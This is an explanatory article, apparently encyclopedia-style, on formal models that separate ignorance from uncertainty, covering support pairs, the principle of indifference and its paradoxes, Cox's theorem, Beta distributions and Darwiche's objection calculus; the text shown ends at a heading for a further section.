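# Ignorance as distinct from uncertainty: formal models of an agent that accepts neither a proposition nor its negation

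## What is the difference between being ignorant and being uncertain?

People are uncertain about a claim when they are not sure whether it is true, whatever the reason. In formal theories of belief, ignorance is the part of uncertainty that comes from a lack of support for either the claim or its negation. The standard model represents a person's opinion about a claim with a single probability, which does not distinguish ignorance from other kinds of uncertainty. Philosophers, statisticians and artificial intelligence researchers have built several models of belief that make this distinction.

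Dubois and Prade (2013) illustrate the difference with a coin in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a conference paper from the late 1980s that went online in 2013. Two people are waiting for the next toss. One has never seen the coin before and knows nothing about how it is weighted. The other has watched a million tosses, exactly half of which came up heads. Neither has any reason to expect heads over tails, so they are equally unsure of the outcome. But the first person has no evidence about this coin, while the second has almost as much as anyone could gather.

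The difference matters once the newcomer and the veteran can gather more evidence. The newcomer could learn a lot from a few tosses, because for all the newcomer knows, the coin nearly always lands heads. The veteran would learn little, since even ten heads in a row would move the recorded share of heads only from 50 percent to 50.0005 percent. Dubois and Prade conclude that a program that reasons from incomplete knowledge and has to explain its reasoning should keep ignorance distinct from randomness, because more evidence may reduce ignorance but can do very little to reduce randomness that long observation has already confirmed.

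In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Formal Representations of Belief*, Konstantin Genin and Franz Huber compare a weathered, misshapen coin from an archaeological dig with a Euro coin that extensive testing has shown to be fair. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who separates the balance of the evidence (which side it favours, and by how much) from its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence is balanced for both coins, but it has weight only for the Euro. Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb argue that ordinary probabilities can still capture this difference, because a probability based on weightier evidence changes less when new evidence arrives. Until then, however, both coins get the same probability of heads.

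### Lack of belief and disbelief

Formal models attach beliefs to sentences. Every sentence A has a negation, not-A, which is true exactly when A is false. For example, the negation of "It will rain in Vienna tomorrow" is "It will not rain in Vienna tomorrow". An agent accepts A if it holds A true outright, and rejects A if it accepts not-A. People act on the sentences they accept. *Full & Partial Belief*, by the philosopher Konstantin Genin, gives the example of someone who believes that New York's A train is running express. That person will plan to take it to Harlem, but will look for the local to reach the Museum of Natural History.

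A person may also accept neither A nor not-A, which philosophers call suspending judgement. If belief were always all or nothing, the only reasonable attitudes would be accepting A, accepting not-A and suspending judgement. Both people waiting for the coin would then be suspending judgement, since neither accepts that it will land heads or that it will not.

Most formal work therefore adds degrees of belief, called credences, which the standard view treats as probabilities between 0 and 1. Credence 1 in A means certainty that A is true, and credence 0 means certainty that it is false. By the rules of probability, a person's credences in A and not-A must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Degrees alone do not distinguish ignorance from uncertainty in the case of the coin. A person with no reason to favour either side would ordinarily give heads a credence of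 0.5, and so would a person who has counted half a million heads in a million tosses.

The fixed sum also hides the distinction between disbelieving a sentence and merely not believing it. Disbelieving A requires evidence that A is false, while not believing A requires no evidence. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) gives the example of a court that dismisses evidence of a suspect's innocence. There is now less reason to believe that the suspect is innocent, but no new evidence of guilt. A juror whose opinion consists of one probability cannot lower their credence in innocence without raising their credence in guilt by the same amount.

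Much of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in what zero belief means. On the usual probability scale, having zero belief in a sentence means being certain that its negation is true. Genin contrasts this with a minority tradition, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen traced back to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, in which zero means no conviction either way. Cohen describes the first scale as running from disproof to proof and the second as running from non-proof to proof. A person can consistently assign zero to both a sentence and its negation on the second scale, but doing so on the first would mean being certain of both.

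### The support pair and the triangle

One remedy is to record two numbers for each sentence A, the support s that the evidence gives A and the support t that it gives not-A. Neither number can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1, because no part of the evidence can count in favour of both A and not-A. The sum can be less than 1. Belief functions, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer introduced, supply such numbers by distributing a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities.

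Dubois and Prade draw the result as a triangle, with s on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical. Every permissible pair (s, t) falls on or inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0) all the evidence supports A and the agent is certain that A is true, while at (0, 1) the agent is certain that A is false. At (0, 0) no evidence supports A or its negation, and the agent is totally ignorant. Every ordinary probability lies on the sloping side between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because s and t add up to 1 there.

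The shortfall, 1 − s − t, measures how ignorant the agent is. It equals 0 anywhere on the sloping side and rises to 1 at the origin. The geometry gives the formula a clear meaning, because every point in the triangle is a weighted mixture of the three corners:

(s, t) = s · (1, 0) + t · (0, 1) + (1 − s − t) · (0, 0)

The first two weights are the shares of certainty that A is true and that A is false, and the rest is the share of total ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly divides what an agent knows into a part that favours A, a part that favours not-A and a part that favours neither. An agent whose beliefs are probabilities has to divide that neutral part between A and not-A.

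The pair (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the sloping side, fits the person who has watched a million tosses. The evidence splits evenly and none of it is missing, so ignorance is 0. The pair (0.2, 0.2) lies on the straight line between that midpoint and the origin. It might describe someone who has seen a handful of tosses, half of them heads. Support is still even, but ignorance is 0.6.

The pair (0.6, 0), on the horizontal axis, can represent a court case. Let A be "the suspect is innocent". Kerkvliet and Meester describe a case in which the only evidence points to innocence, with some weight p. Innocence then has support p, guilt has support 0, and the remaining 1 − p is uncommitted. If p is 0.6, ignorance is 0.4. If the court throws the evidence out, the point moves along the axis to (0, 0). Support for innocence falls to 0, support for guilt stays at 0, and ignorance rises to 1. On the sloping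 side, support for innocence can fall only if support for guilt rises by the same amount.

In the triangle, an ignorant agent is always uncertain. If 1 − s − t is greater than 0, then s and t are both less than 1, so the agent cannot be sure of A or of not-A. But an agent can be uncertain without being ignorant, and this is the case everywhere on the sloping side except at its two ends, where the agent is certain. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the agent is as unsure as anyone can be, but the shortfall is 0. An agent with the pair (0.9, 0.1) is fairly confident of A but still not sure of it, and is not ignorant either.

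Dubois and Prade make this point about a stricter notion, which they call total uncertainty. An agent is totally uncertain when s and t are equal, so its position lies on the line from the origin to (0.5, 0.5). Total ignorance is the origin, so a totally ignorant agent is always totally uncertain. A partially ignorant agent may not be, since an agent at (0.6, 0) is missing 0.4 of the possible support but still leans clearly towards A.

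If heads and tails keep coming up equally often, further tosses move the newcomer to the coin along the same line, from (0, 0) through points such as (0.2, 0.2) towards (0.5, 0.5). The newcomer's ignorance shrinks from 1 towards 0, but the newcomer gets no better at predicting the next toss. If the coin turned out to be heavily biased, the tosses would reduce the newcomer's uncertainty as well.

The pair (s, t) gives both how far an agent leans towards A, which is s − t, and how ignorant the agent is, which is 1 − s − t. Two agents can have the same lean but different amounts of ignorance. An agent at (0.8, 0.2) and one at (0.6, 0) both lean towards A by 0.6, but the first has no ignorance and the second has 0.4. The lean and the ignorance together determine s and t, so they describe an agent as fully as the original pair does.

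Some models with two numbers use only part of the triangle. In possibility theory, a relative of belief functions that grew out of the study of vague terms such as "tall", at least one of s and t is always 0, so every state of belief lies on one of the two axes. This works for the courtroom and total ignorance, but not for a fair coin. Genin and Huber note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the natural treatment of the well-tested Euro makes heads and tails both fully possible. That puts the Euro at the origin of the triangle, where the unknown coin already belongs. To tell ignorance from an even split, a model must therefore record support for each side separately and also allow both sides to have some support at once.

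### Two senses of "admit"

A totally ignorant agent accepts neither A nor not-A. In one of the theories that define ignorance most explicitly, the same agent "admits" both, in a technical sense of the word. This sounds like a contradiction because in everyday English, to admit something is to concede that it is true.

In *Objection-Based Causal Networks*, a paper dating from 1992, the computer scientist Darwiche (2013) proposed objection calculus as an alternative to numerical probabilities. The calculus represents an agent's attitude to a sentence as an objection, the condition under which the agent opposes the sentence. An agent admits a sentence under given conditions if it has no objection to it under those conditions. Admitting is much weaker than accepting, because an agent accepts A only if it rejects not-A, that is, objects to not-A under every condition.

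An agent who has no objection to A and none to not-A admits both sentences under all conditions, and therefore accepts neither. Darwiche calls this agent maximally ignorant about A. The agent does not accept A, because that would require rejecting not-A, to which the agent has no objection. By the same reasoning, the agent does not accept not-A.

An agent that accepts neither a proposition nor its negation is uncertain, but total ignorance means objecting to neither. Someone who has watched a million tosses of a coin accepts neither "heads" nor "tails", but has plenty of evidence against each. Likewise, in objection calculus, an agent may object to A under some conditions and to not-A under others. Such an agent accepts neither sentence but is not maximally ignorant.

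The word "support" can mislead in the same way. In *A Symbolic Generalization*, a conference paper first published in 1992, Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg describe a general theory of belief (Darwiche and Ginsberg 2020). One of their examples has only two degrees of support, "possible" and "impossible", and an agent may rate both "Bird" and "Not bird" as possible while accepting neither. "Possible" is the highest degree, which they write as 1, so full support for a sentence means only that nothing rules it out. The totally ignorant agent therefore gives full support to both sentences, while in the triangle the same agent has the pair (0, 0). Both describe the same state, but their scale measures the absence of evidence against a sentence, and the triangle measures the presence of evidence for it. In the language of belief functions, their scale measures plausibility, which for A is 1 − t.

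Darwiche and Ginsberg observe that an objection to a sentence serves as a reason for its negation, so a description in terms of objections can be converted into one in terms of arguments, and vice versa. Darwiche later developed the version based on arguments in *Argument Calculus and Networks* (2013), which pairs each sentence with the argument for it instead of the objection to it. Having no argument for A corresponds to having no objection to not-A, so an agent with no argument for either A or not-A is in the same position as one with no objection to either.

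## Why can a single probability not express ignorance?

An agent whose credences are probabilities can never be at (0, 0) in the triangle, because its credences in A and not-A must add up to 1. When such an agent has no evidence about a question, it still needs a way to choose its credences. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, states it without mentioning probability: if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes to the others, we should believe each to the same degree.

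Norton considers the principle of indifference close to a platitude, since beliefs should rest on reasons, and a difference in belief would need a difference in reasons. The principle causes trouble only when combined with additivity, the rule that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both be true. If exactly one of n outcomes must occur and all are equally probable, each has probability 1/n. That number depends on how many outcomes are listed, and an ignorant person may have no reason to prefer one list to another.

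### Countries and horses

In an example from Keynes, someone wonders which country a man comes from, knowing only that it is France, Ireland or Great Britain. The principle of indifference gives each country a probability of 1/3. But the same person could list the options as France and the British Isles, which consist of Ireland and Great Britain. Nothing favours either option, so each gets 1/2. France then has a probability of 1/3 on the first list and 1/2 on the second, although the person has the same information about the man in both cases.

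A person could try to do without lists by weighing each proposition only against its own negation. Dubois and Prade show where this leads with a horse race. Let a be "horse 4 will win" and b be "an even-numbered horse will win". Someone who knows nothing about the race has no reason to favour a over not-a, or b over not-b, so all four get a probability of 0.5. But b can come true in two ways: either horse 4 wins, or some other even-numbered horse does. By additivity,

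P(b) = P(a) + P(b and not-a)

0.5 = 0.5 + P(b and not-a)

so P(b and not-a) must be 0. A person who began by knowing nothing about the race is now certain that horses 2, 6 and 8 will lose. The same reasoning about horse 2 would give that horse a probability of 0.5 and make it certain that horse 4 will lose.

With support pairs, a and b can both be at (0, 0), and nothing follows about the other horses. Norton gives two reasons why a probability of 0 for each horse cannot express the same ignorance. First, by additivity, the probabilities of all the horses must add up to 1, so they cannot all be 0. Second, if an agent gives a proposition a probability of 0, no evidence can raise it. When the agent learns some evidence E, its new credence in A is P(A and E) divided by P(E). If P(A) is 0, then P(A and E) is 0 as well, and so is the new credence, however strongly E favours A, whereas ignorance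 ought to be the state that evidence changes most easily.

### Choosing the right list

Defenders of probability reply that these examples misuse the theory. They say the person should first find out how many horses are running, then divide the probability evenly among them. More generally, the principle of indifference should apply only to the finest partition, the most detailed list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. The principle of maximum entropy also leads to equal probabilities. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Without further information, it is highest when every outcome has a probability of 1/n.

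This removes the contradiction if the list is known. In a race with ten horses, horse 4 has a probability of 1/10, the other four even-numbered horses share 4/10, and "an even-numbered horse will win" has a probability of 1/2. Dubois and Prade accept the method for games of chance, where everyone knows that a die has six faces. But they point out that people who build expert systems, programs that reason with knowledge supplied by specialists, often cannot list all the possibilities in advance. They discover new ones later, and the descriptions of those already listed may overlap.

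A catch-all option completes any list, but it is hard to see why it should get the same probability as the others. Suppose a doctor is considering three diseases and "something else", and gives each a probability of 1/4. If the doctor then remembers a fourth disease, each of the five options gets 1/5. The doctor's credence in the first disease has fallen without any evidence against it. Keynes's countries have no obvious finest partition either. Great Britain can be divided into England, Scotland and Wales, which would lower France's probability to 1/5, and those three can be divided further into counties.

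Even when everyone agrees on the list of possibilities, dividing probability evenly among them does not express ignorance. Maximum entropy gives someone who knows nothing about a coin the same credence in heads as someone who has tossed it many times and found it fair. Dubois and Prade suspect that some supporters of maximum entropy confuse representing what a person knows with deciding what that person should do.

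### Wine and water

In Keynes's example, a defender of indifference can reply that the list of three countries is more detailed than the list of two. Norton rules out this kind of reply with a problem adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass contains a mixture of water and wine, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is 1/x, so it also lies between 1/2 and 2.

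If the drinker is indifferent about x, the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1 to 3/2 and from 3/2 to 2 are equally long, so each gets probability 1/3. There is more water than wine when x lies between 1 and 2, which then has probability 2/3. But the drinker could just as well be indifferent about 1/x and divide its range in the same way. There is more water than wine when 1/x lies between 1/2 and 1, and this interval gets only 1/3.

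Neither description is more detailed or more natural than the other. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each into the other, so any reason to prefer the ratio of water to wine is an equally good reason to prefer the ratio of wine to water. Von Mises's version lacked this symmetry because he let the ratio run from 1:1 to 2:1. Norton changed the range so that nobody could appeal to a difference between the two descriptions.

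The symmetry between water and wine narrows the choice of probabilities but does not settle it. If swapping the two makes no difference to what the drinker knows, it should make no difference to the drinker's credences, so "more water than wine" should get 1/2. That rules out a uniform distribution over either ratio. A probability density proportional to 1/x, where x is either ratio, satisfies the symmetry, but so do infinitely many others, because any distribution over the mixtures with more water can be combined with its mirror image over the mixtures with more wine.

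Adding symmetries until only one distribution remains does not work either. Norton supposes that someone knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. The same is then true of 1 − x and of 1 − √(2x − x²), and applying either formula twice gives back x. A person who is ignorant of all three quantities should have the same credences about each. By the first formula, x is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it. The second formula gives a value above 0.134 exactly when x is below 0.5, so x is also as likely to be below 0.5 as above 0.134. Both can be true only if the probability that x lies between 0.134 and 0.5 is 0. Repeating the argument from other starting points leaves no probability anywhere between 0 and 1, although the total must be 1.

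The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who championed the use of such symmetries, admitted in 1973 that the wine and water problem may have too many symmetries for any solution to satisfy them all. In his later textbook, he omitted the admission and dismissed "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a mathematical problem. Norton objects that this is circular, since the only sign of vagueness is that Jaynes's method gives no answer. Jaynes may be right that a statistician needs a better-defined problem before starting work, but this does not provide a probability distribution for someone who has no such problem.

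### White's defence of indifference

Eva reports in *Principles of Indifference* (2019) that the paradoxes have led to widespread rejection of the principle, although some authors try to rescue it by replacing the single probability with imprecise credences. The philosopher Roger White defends it in *Evidential symmetry and mushy credence* (2010) by arguing that the contradiction arises before anyone assigns probabilities. Keynes's example concerns where a man comes from. Suppose the evidence supports France and Great Britain equally, and also supports France and the British Isles equally. It must then support Great Britain and the British Isles equally. But the man might be Irish, so there is surely more reason to think he comes from the British Isles than from Great Britain. White concludes that the mistake lies in judging the evidence to be symmetric in both ways, not in the principle.

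This shows that the paradoxes do not refute the principle on their own, but it leaves an ignorant agent with little guidance. In the wine and water case, an even spread over x conflicts with an even spread over 1/x, and the two descriptions mirror each other, so neither spread can be right. An agent that follows White can still give "more water than wine" a credence of 1/2. But it also needs a credence that x is above 3/2, and the principle does not provide one.

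White also assumes that the British Isles must have more support than Great Britain. Norton requires only that they have at least as much, and he argues that a totally ignorant agent gives both the same "ignorance value", which is not a probability.

### Cox's theorem

Some defenders of probability argue that a rational agent has no alternative to it. They rely on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. As Van Horn explains in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, the theorem covers any system of plausible reasoning that meets certain requirements meant to keep it consistent with deductive logic and common sense. Every such system is probability theory, perhaps with its numbers on a different scale. If a rational agent must accept these requirements, a state of belief that no probability can express is not rational.

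One of Cox's requirements is that an agent's credence in A must determine its credence in not-A. Dubois and Prade object that this assumes what is in dispute, namely that one number is enough to describe both. The requirement rules out any model that allows both (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), where the first number is support for A and the second is support for not-A, because no function of 0.6 can give both 0 and 0.4. Someone who doubts that support for A determines support for not-A therefore has no reason to accept the requirement or the conclusion Cox draws from it.

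In *Re: About Cox approach*, a message in an email discussion, Van Horn (1999) argued that belief in not-A must fall when belief in A rises, because any evidence for A is evidence against not-A. Anyone who raised the first without lowering the second, he said, would have to allow that both might be true. In a reply under the same heading, another participant considered a patient who might have lung cancer. At first, belief in cancer is 0.000001, belief in its absence is 0.95, and the remaining 0.049999 is uncommitted. Learning that the patient has a cough raises belief in cancer to 0.00001 and lowers the uncommitted part to 0.04999, while belief in the absence of cancer stays at 0.95.

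The cough still counts against the absence of cancer, as Van Horn says it must, because it lowers the plausibility of that absence from 0.999999 to 0.99999. This does not require supposing that the patient both has cancer and does not have it. Van Horn's argument shows that evidence for A must change something about not-A, but not that it must reduce support for not-A.

Later versions of the theorem drop the requirement. In *Quantifying Rational Belief*, Caticha (2009) answers several critics of Cox, including Norton, who had called the requirement "alien and arbitrary". Caticha instead assumes that if A and B cannot both be true, belief in "A or B" is a function of belief in A and belief in B. The order in which an agent combines three mutually exclusive sentences should not matter. Caticha shows that, if the function is smooth enough, beliefs can then be rescaled so that they add like probabilities.

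But a function of this kind also rules out total ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about a ten-horse race has no support for "horse 1 will win", for "horse 2 will win" or for "horse 1 or horse 2 will win". If it knows nothing about a coin toss, it has no support for heads or for tails, but full support for "heads or tails". Given the same two zeros, the function would have to return 0 for the horses and 1 for the coin, which no function can do.

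Caticha also defends using a single number directly, arguing that the intensity of a belief can only be greater or smaller. That may well be true of intensity, but Caticha grants that people's relations to statements are too complex for a single number to capture. The intensity of a belief could leave out, among other things, the amount of evidence behind it.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, assumes even less. His degrees of plausibility need not be numbers, some may not be comparable, and the plausibility of A need not determine that of not-A. Under three of his four requirements, plausibility should not change when a sentence is reworded in a logically equivalent way, a new symbol is defined or irrelevant information is added. The fourth requires that B be strictly more plausible than A if, given what the agent knows, A implies B but B does not imply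 A.

Van Horn proves that the plausibility of a sentence must then correspond to the share of possible cases in which it is true. If an agent knows only that a win for horse 4 would be a win for an even-numbered horse, there are three possible cases: horse 4 wins, another even-numbered horse wins, or no even-numbered horse wins. So "horse 4 will win" gets 1/3 and "an even-numbered horse will win" gets 2/3. These probabilities still depend on how the cases are listed. An agent that knows only that a man comes from either France or the British Isles gives France a probability of 1/2. If it then learns that the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland, there are three cases, and the probability of France falls to 1/3. Keynes had already rejected the idea that such knowledge makes the man any more likely to come from the British Isles.

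Van Horn's fourth requirement is the one that excludes total ignorance, and White needs the same assumption to show that the evidence about the countries cannot be symmetric in both ways. Van Horn's reason for the requirement is that an even-numbered horse wins whenever horse 4 wins, but can also win when horse 4 loses. That is a good reason to consider an even-numbered winner more likely than horse 4. But if the degrees measure how much evidence an agent has, an agent with no evidence about the race should be able to have a degree of 0 for both outcomes.

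### Ignorance as openness to evidence

The best defense of single probabilities builds on Skyrms and Leitgeb's suggestion that the newcomer's and the veteran's credences respond differently to evidence. To represent this difference, each person needs probabilities for the coin's bias (its long-run share of heads) as well as for the next toss.

A common choice is the family of Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) gives a bias of π a density proportional to πᵃ⁻¹(1 − π)ᵇ⁻¹, and the resulting credence that the next toss will land heads is a/(a + b). After n heads and m tails, the distribution becomes Beta(a + n, b + m). Beta(1, 1) is perfectly flat, so every bias is equally probable, while Beta(1000, 1000) has a narrow peak at 0.5. Suppose that the coin then lands heads ten times in a row:

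| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the bias | 0.29 | 0.011 |
| Credence, before any toss, in ten heads in a row | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Credence in heads after ten heads in a row | 0.917 | 0.502 |

After ten heads in a row, an agent that starts with Beta(1, 1) ends with Beta(11, 1), and its credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 11/12. An agent that starts with Beta(1000, 1000) ends with Beta(1010, 1000), and its credence barely changes from 1/2. Even before any tosses, the first agent considers ten heads in a row about 90 times as likely as the second does. A complete probability function, which also covers longer runs of tosses, therefore distinguishes the two agents even though they start with the same credence in heads.

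Lassiter (2020), in *Representing credal imprecision*, develops this reply with hierarchical models, in which the probability of one event depends on other quantities that are themselves uncertain. In one example, the winner of a football match depends on how skilled each team is and how consistently it plays. If nothing is known about either team, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of winning, but with wide uncertainty about their skill. After each team has won 15 of their 30 matches against each other, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty about which team is better is much smaller. Lassiter concludes that we can represent the difference between a well-informed estimate and a guess without giving up single probability functions.

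These models capture how much an agent expects to learn, which is an important part of the difference between the newcomer and the veteran. But an agent can be open to evidence without being ignorant. Suppose a box contains one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and someone draws a coin by a method known to be fair. An observer who knows all this has evidence that the first toss is exactly as likely to land heads as tails, so the support pair for heads is (0.5, 0.5) and there is no ignorance. Yet a single toss will move the observer's credence in heads on the next toss from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, while a first head would move an agent with Beta(1, 1) only to 2/3.

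An agent can also be ignorant without being open to evidence. Someone who has never seen the coin but is convinced that it is fair might start with Beta(1000, 1000). Someone who started with Beta(1, 1) and then watched 999 heads and 999 tails would have the same distribution. Their credences would then respond to further tosses in the same way, although only the second person has any evidence.

A hierarchical model does not help the juror who loses the evidence of innocence either, because credences in innocence and guilt must still add up to 1.

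Choosing Beta(1, 1) also brings back the principle of indifference. An even spread over the bias gives a probability of 1/2 that the bias is below 0.5. Someone could instead spread probability evenly over the chance of two heads in a row, which is the square of the bias. The bias is below 0.5 when its square is below 0.25, so the probability that the bias is below 0.5 would then be 1/4. Even distributions that treat heads and tails alike can lead to different credences. After ten heads in a row, an agent that started with Beta(2, 2) has a credence of 0.86 in heads, and one that started with Beta(0.5, 0.5) has a credence of 0.95.

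Lassiter concedes that the evidence does not justify such specific ways of learning. He argues on practical grounds that an arbitrary choice is better than none, because no agent can learn from experience without some starting assumptions. An agent can avoid choosing a single probability function by representing its belief with a set of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes, although Lassiter argues that this makes learning harder. If an agent does choose Beta(1, 1) for practical reasons, its credence of 11/12 after ten heads reflects that choice as well as the tosses.

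## How can ignorance be defined from objections to a sentence and to its negation?

An agent whose beliefs are probabilities needs a number for every claim, including claims it knows nothing about. In the doctoral thesis *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, Darwiche (1993) describes encountering this problem in 1989 while helping to build a program at Stanford that monitored patients in intensive care. When Darwiche asked the project's expert for probabilities, the expert often replied, "I don't have these numbers". Other project members were uncomfortable with some of the probabilities the program computed.

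Objection calculus replaces each number with a sentence that states when the agent would oppose a claim. The agent can object to the claim under one condition and to its negation under another. Darwiche defines the agent's ignorance as the condition under which the agent objects to neither.

### Objections in place of numbers

The calculus uses two formal languages that have no basic sentences in common. The first contains the sentences that the agent has beliefs about, such as "My shoes are wet". The second contains the conditions that make up objections, such as "I did not step on the grass". A belief state Φ gives each sentence A of the first language an objection Φ(A) in the second.

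In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to". The word "true" stands for any tautology, a sentence that logic alone guarantees, and "false" stands for any contradiction. An objection equivalent to "false" can never apply, so it amounts to having no objection. Darwiche defines the agent's possible attitudes to A as follows, where α is any condition:

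- The agent objects to A under α if α entails Φ(A).
- The agent admits A under α if α entails ¬Φ(A).
- The agent rejects A if Φ(A) ≡ true, so that it objects to A under every condition.
- The agent accepts A if it rejects ¬A.

Suppose A is "If the grass is wet, my shoes are wet". The agent objects to A under "I did not step on the grass" and admits A under "I stepped on the grass". Under "It is dark", the agent does neither, because darkness does not settle whether anyone stepped on the grass.

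A belief state must meet three consistency conditions:

1. Φ(true) ≡ false. The agent has no objection to a tautology.
2. Φ(A ∨ B) ≡ Φ(A) ∧ Φ(B). The agent objects to "A or B" exactly when it objects to A and also to B.
3. If A ≡ B, then Φ(A) ≡ Φ(B). Equivalent sentences have equivalent objections.

These conditions correspond to the rules that a tautology has probability 1, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up, and that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. The second condition is more general than the addition rule because it also holds when A and B can both be true. Adding the probabilities of rain and of a running sprinkler would count the cases with both twice, but repeating a condition in a conjunction doesn't change what the conjunction means.

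Because A ∨ ¬A is a tautology, the first two conditions together give

Φ(A) ∧ Φ(¬A) ≡ false

so the agent can never object to a sentence and its negation at once. Darwiche gives an example that breaks this rule. Someone objects to "Tweety flies" if Tweety is wingless or sick, and to "Tweety does not fly" if Tweety is a bird. If Tweety turns out to be a sick bird, this person has to reject both sentences. The rule does not require that one of the two objections always apply, however, and this leaves room for ignorance.

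### The definition of ignorance

Darwiche defines the ignorance of a belief state Φ about A as

Υ(A) = ¬Φ(A) ∧ ¬Φ(¬A)

Ignorance defined this way is a sentence in the language of conditions, not a number. It is the weakest condition under which the agent admits both A and ¬A, so every other such condition entails it. Swapping A and ¬A leaves the formula unchanged, so an agent is exactly as ignorant about a sentence as about its negation.

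The definition divides the ways the world could be into three groups. The agent's objections rule out ¬A and leave A where Φ(¬A) holds, rule out A and leave ¬A where Φ(A) holds, and leave both where neither holds. Υ(A) describes this third group. The three groups match the corners of the triangle of support pairs. If the conditions were assigned probabilities, the probability of Φ(¬A) would be the support s for A, that of Φ(A) would be the support t for ¬A, and that of Υ(A) would be the shortfall, 1 − s − t.

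An agent is maximally ignorant about A if Υ(A) is a tautology. This happens only if Φ(A) ≡ Φ(¬A) ≡ false, meaning the agent has no objection to A or to ¬A. An agent is minimally ignorant about A if Υ(A) is a contradiction. One of the two objections then always applies, and they can never both apply, so Φ(A) ≡ ¬Φ(¬A). An agent that accepts A is minimally ignorant about it, but so are some agents that accept neither A nor ¬A.

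An agent is no more ignorant about A than about B if Υ(A) entails Υ(B), meaning that whenever it admits both A and ¬A, it also admits both B and ¬B. Some pairs of questions cannot be ranked this way. For example, an agent may be ignorant about one question when the sprinkler is faulty and about another when it is dark. Neither condition entails the other, so the agent is not more ignorant about either question.

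### Birds and flight

Darwiche illustrates these ideas with an agent that wonders whether an animal is a bird and whether it flies. The language of conditions has a single basic sentence, "normal". The agent starts with four objections:

| Sentence | Objection |
|---|---|
| It is a bird and it flies | not normal |
| It is a bird and it does not fly | normal |
| It is not a bird and it flies | true (always applies) |
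| It is not a bird and it does not fly | false (never applies) |

So the agent expects normal birds to fly and abnormal ones not to, and it is certain that nothing except birds can fly. The second consistency condition gives the remaining objections. For example, "It is a bird" means that it is a bird that flies or a bird that does not, so the objection to it is the conjunction of the first two objections in the table:

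Φ(bird) ≡ ¬normal ∧ normal ≡ false

Φ(¬bird) ≡ true ∧ false ≡ false

Φ(fly) ≡ ¬normal ∧ true ≡ ¬normal

Φ(¬fly) ≡ normal ∧ false ≡ false

The agent has no objection to "bird" or to its negation, so its ignorance about "bird" is a tautology, and therefore maximal. Its ignorance about "fly" is

Υ(fly) ≡ ¬(¬normal) ∧ ¬false ≡ normal

If things are not normal, the animal does not fly, whether or not it is a bird. If they are normal, it could be a bird that flies or some other animal that does not. Since "normal" entails any tautology, the agent is less ignorant about flight than about whether the animal is a bird.

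Darwiche also uses this example to compare beliefs. A sentence A is no more believed than B if B faces no more objection than A does (Φ(B) entails Φ(A)) and ¬A faces no more objection than ¬B does (Φ(¬A) entails Φ(¬B)). In probability theory, either condition would imply the other, but here one can hold without the other. The agent has no objection to "bird", ¬bird or ¬fly, but it has an objection to "fly". For that reason alone, it believes "bird" more than "fly", although it is maximally ignorant about "bird" and has no reason to think that the animal is one.

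### What the agent learns from seeing a bird

Suppose that the agent now observes that the animal is a bird. When an agent observes a sentence A that it does not reject, its new objection to B is

Φ_A(B) ≡ true, if Φ(A ∧ B) ≡ true

Φ_A(B) ≡ Φ(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬Φ(A), otherwise

The second line removes the objection to A, which the observation has overruled, from the objection to "A and B". The first line keeps rejected sentences rejected. Without it, an agent certain that A and B could not both be true would, after observing A, object to B only under the condition ¬Φ(A), and it might no longer be certain.

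The agent had no objection to "bird", so there is nothing to remove:

Φ_bird(fly) ≡ ¬normal ∧ ¬false ≡ ¬normal

Φ_bird(¬fly) ≡ normal ∧ ¬false ≡ normal

Its ignorance about "fly" is now normal ∧ ¬normal, a contradiction.

| | Before the observation | After observing a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to "fly" | not normal | not normal |
| Objection to "not fly" | none | normal |
| Ignorance about "fly" | normal | none |
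| Accepts "fly" or "not fly"? | neither | neither |

The agent accepts neither "fly" nor "not fly" at any point, because neither "normal" nor "not normal" is a tautology. But its ignorance about flight has fallen to the minimum, because it knows that the bird flies if things are normal and does not fly otherwise. It only doesn't know whether things are normal.

The definition does not apply to that question, because "normal" belongs to the language of conditions and Φ gives objections only to sentences of the other language. Darwiche keeps the languages separate because objections play the role that numbers play in probability theory, and an agent cannot observe a degree of support. The agent can still draw conclusions about the conditions from what it observes. Its original objection to "It is a bird and it flies" was "not normal". If it sees the bird fly, it can negate that objection and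 conclude that things are normal. Darwiche's method for finding faults in electronic circuits works this way.

If the agent gives "normal" a probability of 0.9, the support pair for "fly" is (0, 0.1) before the observation, and ignorance is 0.9. After the observation, the pair is (0.9, 0.1), which lies on the sloping side of the triangle, where ignorance is 0. The agent is still unsure whether the bird flies, but a single probability can now express that uncertainty.

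### Ignorance depends on the choice of conditions

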